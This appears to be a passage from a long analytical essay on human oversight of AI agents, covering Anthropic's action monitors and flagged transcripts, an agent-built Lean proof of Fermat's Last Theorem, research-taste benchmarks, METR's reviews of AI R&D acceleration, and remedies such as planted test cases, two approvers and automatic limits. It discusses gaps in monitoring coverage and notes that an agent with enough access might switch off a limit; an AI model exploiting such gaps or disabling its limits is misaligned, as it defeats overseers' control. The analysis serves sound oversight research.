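Anthropic has automated much of the checking too. One AI monitor examines agents' actions before they take effect. According to IT之家, in August 2026 it covered more than a billion decisions by agents inside the company and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 actions that month. A second set of monitors reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. About 50 of the most urgent go to a person.

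A human reviewer therefore sees about one flagged transcript in 2,000. This could be a very good use of an expert's time, since having people approve each command catches few dangerous ones. But the expert depends heavily on the monitors' ranking. If 200 of the flagged transcripts contained something serious, people would see at most 50 of them even with a perfect ranking. They would also miss anything the monitors didn't flag.

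In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the reviewers have formal authority over all the agents' work but can have real authority only over the small part that reaches them. The monitors and their designers have real authority over the rest. Replacing an experienced reviewer with a novice would change the outcome in at most about 50 cases a week.

### A proof that a computer could check

People can safely accept far more mathematics than they could ever read if a computer checks the proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in 1995 in 129 pages that took experts months to verify. The new proof is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks that every step follows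 from earlier ones.

In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that a single researcher directed dozens of Claude agents for 11 days. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that splits each statement into smaller ones and tracks which still need a proof. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote none of the mathematics. The agents produced 13 million lines of code and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026).

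Reading the proof at one line per second, without sleeping, would take 150 days. Nobody had to read it all because Lean checked it. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had led a human effort to produce such a proof since 2024, compiled the code himself and ran the standard checks, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He confirmed that the proof assumes only the axioms of mathematics.

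Lean doesn't check whether a formal statement means what people think it means, so it would also have accepted a proof of a slightly different theorem if the agents had written one. A mathematician therefore still has to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on, but this is much less work than following the proof. Lean also doesn't check whether a proof was worth having. The Next Web paraphrased Buzzard as saying that the result "tells us nothing about mathematics".

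Anthropic later repeated the project without a researcher directing it. A team of 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. An AI classifier checked every shell command and file edit before it ran. But Martin says that Anthropic gave the agents 60 statements to prove, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the definitions they needed, and 47 smaller results already proved in the first project. The instructions therefore already contained much of the judgment about how to divide up the problem.

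The project shows that one person can direct a huge amount of AI work if software can reliably check the result. Few of a lab's important decisions can be checked this way. Tests can show whether a program gives the right output in the cases somebody thought to test, but no equivalent of Lean can prove that a company should run a particular experiment or release a particular model.

### Can people still choose experiments better?

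Researchers often call the ability to make such choices "taste". It includes picking a problem worth solving, designing experiments, and working out what the results mean. Taste seems to need longer practice than any other skill used in a lab, and until recently most people thought AI was bad at it.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested the second and third parts in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight research tasks of the kind that frontier labs do, such as choosing training data or training a small language model. In each run, a person or an AI model acted as the researcher and described experiments in words. The same AI coder, Claude Opus 4.8, always carried out the experiments and reported the results, so the researchers' programming skill didn't affect the comparison. Each researcher had up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip to get the highest score they could.

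The human researchers were 24 experts who had recently worked at places including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each task. If a model needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40 hours of computing, its "compute multiplier" would be 2.

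Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $282 per run, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The typical expert presumably did worse than the best one, so Opus 5.5's lead over an ordinary experienced researcher may be larger. The multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This is strong evidence against assuming that an experienced person will choose better experiments than the AI system they supervise. Opus 5.5 was clearly better at the task as Jaffe and Sherburn defined it, but several of their other findings suggest what a person could still add.

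Experts were better at judging whether a result meant anything. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores because training is partly random. If a method scores 70 in one run and 72 in another by chance, a change that brings the score to 71.5 may have done nothing. The strongest human researchers measured this random variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another recent model, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

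People also usually have to decide what counts as success. Each TasteVal task came with a clear score that researchers could check in minutes, while real research rarely has one. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, that drop could be due to chance, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see the score. A fairer comparison would withhold the score from both people and models.

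Experience gave people less of an advantage in originality than one might expect. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI researchers' final submissions, and none contained a major component that was new to the literature, nor did any of the human experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined existing methods, 20% followed a known recipe, and 8% substantially changed a method.

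TasteVal did not test how well people choose which problems to work on. Experience may matter most there, but it is hard to show that experts are good at it. Anthropic built the TASTE benchmark from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between pairs of research proposals. Researchers' initial preferences agreed with other researchers' only about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After discussion and after filtering for confident ratings, Anthropic estimated that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's choices 77% of the time. The best model it tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%.

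People may therefore still be better at choosing problems, but the benchmark measured agreement with experts, not whether the proposals led to good research. The experts' judgment may also be unreliable, because researchers, like other approvers, seldom learn whether a proposal they rejected would have worked.

Another Anthropic experiment compared Claude and human researchers at difficult moments in real projects. A second Claude model, which knew how each project had turned out, judged whose next step was better. Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. But a blog post, *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, points out that Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. Even a mediocre adviser can look good on such a test, so the result doesn't show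 that Claude makes better decisions than researchers overall. It does suggest that Claude could help them catch some of their errors, and the rise to 64% suggests that it is getting better at this.

None of these experiments tested an expert supervising an AI researcher. TasteVal's experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, and the AI researchers had no experts to overrule them. An experiment to measure what an experienced approver adds would have to let both experts and novices veto the model's proposals, then compare the results.

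### What Anthropic's own staff worry about

Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them (*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, 2025). More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work to Claude. They mostly handed over tasks whose results were easy to check and kept high-level design for themselves.

Several employees worried about what Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". Supervising Claude takes coding skills, which people may lose if Claude does the coding. One employee worried much more about being able to supervise AI safely than about being able to do the work alone. Another said that people who hunt for a fault by hand read a lot of irrelevant documents and code, but learn how the whole system works as they do so. They miss that learning when Claude finds the fault immediately.

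Others disagreed. One engineer admitted losing skills but said they "could come back if they ever needed to". Some staff solved problems without Claude to keep in practice. The study recorded these opinions but didn't test anyone's skills, so it can't show who was right.

One security engineer recalled that Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest. Someone without much experience might have been impressed and approved it. This is one anecdote from someone describing their own expertise, but it fits the experiments in which more experienced radiologists rejected more of the AI's mistakes.

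The study also describes junior employees asking senior colleagues for less help. One employee said that 80–90% of their questions now went to Claude. A senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Garicano's model predicts this shift when knowledge becomes easier to get than a colleague's attention.

When a junior asks a senior colleague a question, the senior may also notice that the junior is about to make a mistake. If the junior asks Claude how to delete some old records, Claude may give a good answer, while a senior colleague might have asked why the junior wanted to delete them. The study didn't measure how often such conversations used to prevent errors, or whether Claude now asks such questions itself.

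Some authority seems to have moved from specialists to colleagues in other roles. Engineers who normally work on servers built user interfaces, and researchers made their own visualizations. Employees without technical jobs used Claude to fix network and code problems. One senior engineer said the tools made juniors "more bold" about the projects they would take on. In all these cases, people approve work they couldn't have done themselves and often couldn't fully check. But employees estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, so some of these decisions are new and were not previously made by someone more experienced.

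The study has serious limits. The staff volunteered, gave their names and were assessing their own employer's product. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which are now far behind the best models, so they may delegate much more today. In the study's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, Anthropic asked how many years people had worked in software engineering, with options from "less than 3" to "15+". The published results do not compare people by experience, so readers cannot tell from them whether junior staff delegate more or check less than senior staff.

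### What outside reviewers found

Decisions about new models depend on evidence that only a few people have seen. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined some of it at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews and studied unpublished data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models.

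METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Globaia's summary, AI mostly sped up the work by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without them. This is good evidence that people at Anthropic still made the biggest technical decisions in October.

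The number matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. But a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it seemed plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

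METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

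The dispute was about what to tell people who could not see the data, not whether AI speeds up research by 1.97 or 2 times, since no one can measure the speedup that precisely. An approver who read only the public version would have thought the company was further from the threshold than one who read the private version, however experienced either was.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR said the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had also shown that people are bad at answering such questions accurately, so even excellent engineers may have misjudged how much AI had sped them up.

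Even people who study AI progress closely can misjudge it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If AI research has doubled in speed within a year, a senior person's sense of what a new model can do may be out of date by the time they have to approve it. This is an inference, but it suggests that recent practice with the newest models could be more useful for some decisions than decades in the field.

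Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions either, because Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it, even after seeing all the data.

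METR's reviews are about the pace and risk of automated research. They don't show who inside Anthropic wrote the disputed conclusions, how much experience those people had, or whether senior managers questioned them. They also don't cover OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

### Juniors, AI systems or a few senior people?

The evidence that authority has moved to juniors is weak. Juniors at Anthropic ask for less help and attempt more ambitious work, but there are no public figures on who approved code before and after the company adopted AI agents. Senior engineers may still review the riskiest changes, or juniors may now accept thousands of changes that a senior would once have checked. Only records of individual approvals could show which is true.

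The evidence that real authority has moved to AI systems is much stronger for everyday technical work. Claude writes nearly all of Anthropic's code, leads about a quarter of its research and development by the company's estimate, and reviews far more of the agents' actions than people do. One can infer that Claude makes most of the detailed decisions, but Anthropic measured tasks and actions, not decisions. People could still control the outcome by choosing goals carefully and testing results well, as they did in the Fermat project.

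The largest decisions seem to have stayed with a few senior people. They probably see a smaller share of the work than their predecessors did, because the amount of work has grown much faster than the number of people who can read it. They also rely on summaries, some of which come from AI. For example, an executive who asks how much of the research Claude leads will get an estimate that Claude helped produce. These people could also become less able to question what they are told if, as in one model of declining skill, better checkers reduce the incentive to practice. Nobody has measured whether this is happening at any lab.

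These senior people may have good judgment from long experience, but it helps with a release decision only if the summary they read includes whatever would have made them hesitate. If an engineer knows that a test was badly designed but the summary includes only the passing result, a chief executive will probably approve the release, whether they have three years of experience or thirty.

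## Which measures keep competent people in the decision?

A measure to improve approvals works only if it addresses the reason that bad proposals get through. Sending every request to a senior engineer won't help if the engineer approves them unread, and extra training won't help an approver who never sees the file that matters. Each of the four problems calls for different measures:

| Problem | Measures | Main cost |
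|---|---|---|
| Less experienced people decide | Reserving high-stakes actions for qualified people; two approvers | Delay and experts' time |
| Experts lose skill | Required practice, with tests | Slower work during practice |
| Beginners never gain skill | Supervised work without AI; simulation | Instructors' time and lower output |
| Approvers stop looking | Fewer requests; planted test cases; judging before seeing the AI's answer | Missed dangers, false alarms or extra time |

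Lawmakers have done more to require competent approvers of AI than to make organizations check that those approvers can still catch errors.

### Reserving decisions for qualified people

An organization can save its experts' time by sending them only actions that are irreversible or could do great harm. Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 actions a day, 20 of them irreversible, and an expert needs five minutes to examine each one properly. Examining only those 20 would take 100 minutes instead of the more than 83 hours needed for all 1,000.

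The experiments with radiologists suggest that qualified people often catch more errors, but they did not test a rule limiting who may approve which actions. Such a rule works only if someone sorts the actions correctly beforehand. "Terraform destroy" is obviously dangerous, but a request to email report.csv looks harmless even when the file contains private invoices. Grigorev was qualified, so the rule would not have saved his database; he needed a request that listed what the command would delete.

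Reserving decisions can also make them too slow, as when the Air Force began requiring its permission for every Patriot launch. And a qualification may test the wrong skill. The US exam for designers of trading algorithms, for instance, does not cover what is on their own firm's servers.

Another option is to require two approvers, either of whom can stop an action. Suppose both are novices who each catch 26% of bad proposals and refuse 5% of good ones, as in the earlier signal detection example. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch about 45% of bad proposals (1 − 0.74²) and refuse almost 10% of good ones. A single novice willing to refuse that many good proposals would catch about 38% of bad ones, so most of the improvement comes from refusing more. One expert who refuses only 5% of good proposals would catch 64% of bad ones.

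The two approvers' mistakes are often related because they look at the same screen and receive the same AI advice. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. Each approver may also assume that the other has looked carefully. Gaube and colleagues documented the oversight of an AI hiring system and found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

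Approvers can avoid some of this by judging separately. The EU's AI Act requires separate judgments in one case, according to the European Commission's online copy of *Article 14*. Before anyone acts on a match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must verify it separately. The requirement does not apply to police, border or asylum authorities where it is disproportionate under the law.

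### Practice that somebody measures

The US federal regulation *§ 55.53 Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) requires reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep their licenses active. That is 56 or 60 hours, about 11% of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must work 40 hours under a qualified colleague, including a full tour of the plant, before they can resume their duties.

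An operator could easily spend 56 hours on shift without anything going wrong. According to Gan and Gan, operators must therefore also pass an operating test every year and practice specified emergencies, in a simulator where necessary. A company that copied only the rule about hours could certify people who had spent all 56 hours approving routine requests.

Airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they fly. The eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* lets them do these in an approved simulator. Pilots who miss the deadline must requalify under an examiner, which includes handling an engine failure during takeoff and flying an instrument approach to the lowest permitted limits, as Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* explains.

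Takeoffs and landings are easy to count, but they are only part of manual flying. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, because manual handling errors had increased. Gan and Gan report that a 2016 audit by the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at manual flying. The FAA also wasn't measuring how often pilots flew manually and was poorly placed to find out.

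The case for required practice rests partly on the finding that recent flying predicts manual skill better than total experience does. That finding is observational, so it cannot show how much practice a rule should require. It is also uncertain how much skill experts lose when they use AI. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study did not find significantly fewer adenomas per colonoscopy or fewer advanced growths, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. They also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Students with calculators are very different from experts supervising AI, but the reviews are a reason not to assume that every tool weakens its users' skills.

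An organization should therefore test its approvers without AI before it pays for extensive practice. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the reactor rules to require a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular tests on cases with known answers, and supervision for anyone who returns after falling short. They would base the minimum on how many errors people need to catch rather than on hours. For example, catching 90% of errors while stopping 5% of good proposals requires a d′ of about 2.9, well above the expert's d′ of 2 in the earlier example.

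The cost of requiring a minimum level of reviewer skill depends on how much the organization has let its people's skills decline. Gan and Gan's model includes a possible requirement that a company's reviewers catch at least half of all errors whenever the automated checker fails. Companies with the two weaker checkers already keep enough skill to meet it, but total costs would rise by about 15% for the company with the best checker.

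### Teaching beginners without the AI

Beginners can learn by doing some real work without AI while someone experienced watches. The supervision matters because people often use AI even when told not to, as some did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot. Working unaided is slower, and supervising it takes up time that AI was supposed to save senior people. A company may also be reluctant to pay for training if its trainees could soon leave for a competitor.

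Simulation is better suited to rare disasters. It also provides the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for expertise and that approvers seldom get at work. A company could recreate Grigorev's files as they were that evening and ask trainees whether to approve the destroy command. An instructor could then show them what it would have deleted. The Army's trial of coaching Patriot crews used a similar principle.

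The best evidence that simulated practice works comes from medicine. In 2011 William McGaghie and colleagues pooled 14 studies and found that simulation combined with repeated, coached practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. Those skills were mostly well-defined procedures, though, and approving an agent's actions involves a much wider range of situations. Gan and Gan caution that organizations have to check, for each task, whether exercises cover the variety of cases that people used to meet in routine work. Trainees who practice only on deleted databases, for example, may get good at spotting deletions without learning to spot other problems.

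### Keeping approvers attentive

If approvers have stopped looking, the simplest measure is to ask them less often. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which four groups of three people checked an AI system's grading of student tests in their own fields. Each participant had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak or to concentrate on borderline grades, but these preferences don't show whether they caught more errors that way. Asking less often is also risky, because whoever decides which requests to skip may skip the harmful ones.

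Planted test cases address the reluctance to refuse that develops when nearly every request is harmless. In a 2007 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for targets such as weapons in luggage. They missed far more targets when only 1–2% of the images contained one than when half did, because they had become less willing to report a target, not worse at telling the images apart. Several remedies failed, but after short retraining sessions with many targets and full feedback, people stayed willing to report targets when these became rare again.

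An organization could do the same by occasionally inserting a dangerous command, disconnected so that it can't do harm, among the real requests and telling the approver afterwards whether they caught it. An expert who had merely become reluctant to refuse could then catch many more bad proposals, but would also raise more false alarms. An unskilled approver would gain less, unless the feedback also taught them what to look for.

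Planted cases also measure how well approvers tell bad requests from good ones. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 bad cases and 100 good ones give d′ with a standard error of about 0.25, which is enough to distinguish a d′ of 1 from a d′ of 2 but not to detect small differences. An approver who met one planted case each working day would need about five months to see 100, but a team of 20 would see that many between them in a week. The results cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Approvers may also learn to recognize planted cases, so the cases have to look like real requests.

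Another measure is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two other designs with 199 participants, who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants made a choice before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions significantly more than showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

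Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a company that chooses tools by user satisfaction may well reject them. These designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. Tschandl and colleagues' participants recorded their own judgment first, but wrong advice about skin lesions still made them less accurate.

The method suits a doctor reading a scan better than a person approving an agent's command, because the approver has no separate diagnosis to make. The approver could instead write down what they expect the command to change before reading the agent's explanation. That would take too long for hundreds of routine commands but not for a few dangerous ones.

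### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates both the companies that supply "high-risk" AI systems and the organizations that use them. Under Article 14, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

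The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Requiring all of these is sensible, because overseers need both the expertise to recognize what to refuse and the authority to refuse it. But the law does not define the competence each job requires. Gan and Gan point out that it also does not specify how people should maintain their competence once AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they could manage without AI.

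Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules for high-risk systems will apply in two stages:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
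| Systems for listed sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2028 |

The July amendments also softened the Act's broader requirement that organizations ensure their staff understand AI well enough. Organizations now need only take measures to support that understanding.

Organizations have little guidance on what will count as compliance. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk AI, the one on quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system well enough. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that companies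 tend to point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who has formal authority, but not whether they could spot an error.

The Act would also leave out many of the approvals that matter here. It exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and a coding agent that maintains an ordinary website would probably not count as high-risk.

### Can human approval make a flawed system look safe?

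*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 such policies and argues that they fail to protect people and also do harm. According to Green, people generally can't provide the required oversight, because they follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. He argues that requiring a person to approve each decision gives governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have rejected, and lets them blame that person when something goes wrong.

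The evidence for the first part of this argument is good but not uniform. Even very experienced radiologists followed more than half of the wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment, but advanced radiology residents resisted misleading estimates well. The second part is harder to establish. Green's review of policies shows that they rely on human oversight without evidence that it works, but such a review can't show how many agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they couldn't have promised that a person would check it.

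Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and provide evidence that any human oversight they propose will work. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would take longer and might delay useful systems, but it would make the agency responsible for proving that its safeguard works, instead of leaving the approver to make it work.

Gaube and colleagues are more hopeful about human oversight. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, not by whether a person signed something. For oversight to work, the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it, interpret it correctly, be able to act, and have a practical way to intervene. Grigorev's approval failed the first condition, so reading the same prompt more attentively would not have solved the problem.

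They also recommend several layers of oversight, so that the person approving individual decisions is not the only protection. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report, a developer might notice that the AI has been getting worse for months, and a compliance officer might order the hospital to retrain it.

Gaube and colleagues turned these ideas into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They say it clarified people's responsibilities and revealed risks, such as the confusion between the two overseers in hiring. They did not measure whether the template reduced errors, so their study is better evidence of how to find gaps in a plan than of how to make oversight work.

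Gaube and colleagues agree with Green that oversight is sometimes impossible, and that a badly designed version can create an illusion of control. They disagree mainly about what to do before anyone has evidence. Green would not let an agency rely on human oversight until it had shown that the oversight worked, while the template helps organizations improve the oversight they have. Green's approach seems right for decisions that could do serious, irreversible harm. An agency could run a trial with planted errors before it adopts a system, and if approvers missed most of them, it could no longer claim that their consent made the system safe. For a tool that drafts routine letters, filling in the template and fixing problems as they appear would probably be enough.

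### Automatic limits instead of approval

Some decisions don't need an approver if a machine can enforce a simple limit. Amazon's database service, for example, has a setting that prevents a database from being deleted until someone turns the setting off. It would have blocked the command that Grigorev approved, whether or not he understood it. A company could also keep deleted data for a week, so that people could undo many mistakes that would otherwise be permanent.

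Automatic limits have a better record than many human approvals. A Citigroup trader overrode every warning about a mistaken order, but automatic controls blocked about 57% of it by value before it reached the trading algorithm, and other controls later suspended most of the rest. The automated check in Claude Code caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Engineers can fully test a limit on order size because it follows a fixed rule, but an AI model that judges commands can make mistakes.

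US nuclear regulators have recently accepted a similar trade. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, their rules let some new reactors use operators who don't hold individual licenses. The designers must first show that the plant's design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to control an accident.

A limit can still fail if people set it badly. Citigroup had loosened one of its controls during the pandemic and not reviewed it, and Knight's $2 million limit did not stop any orders. An agent with enough access might also turn a limit off, so it must not be able to change the setting. Engineers should therefore try to break a limit in a copy of the system, and test it again whenever the system changes. Gan and Gan recommend scoring an AI checker by itself on new cases from current work. A falling score could reveal that the checker is failing even if it appears to be running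 normally.

Choosing a limit also takes experienced judgment, but experts can spend days on the choice and study past errors first, and the limit then applies to thousands of actions. This uses their skill better than giving them a few seconds to judge each command. It also creates a new risk, because people who rely on a good automatic check have less reason to maintain their own skills.

Limits are least useful where nobody can define a bad action in advance. Whether to treat a frail patient or release a new AI model depends on too many particulars for a fixed rule. Even then, a limit can require someone to check before the action goes ahead. Before the Minab strike, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. Instead of relying on warnings, the military could have blocked any target that nobody had rechecked within the past year. An analyst would still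 have had to recognize a school in the new images.
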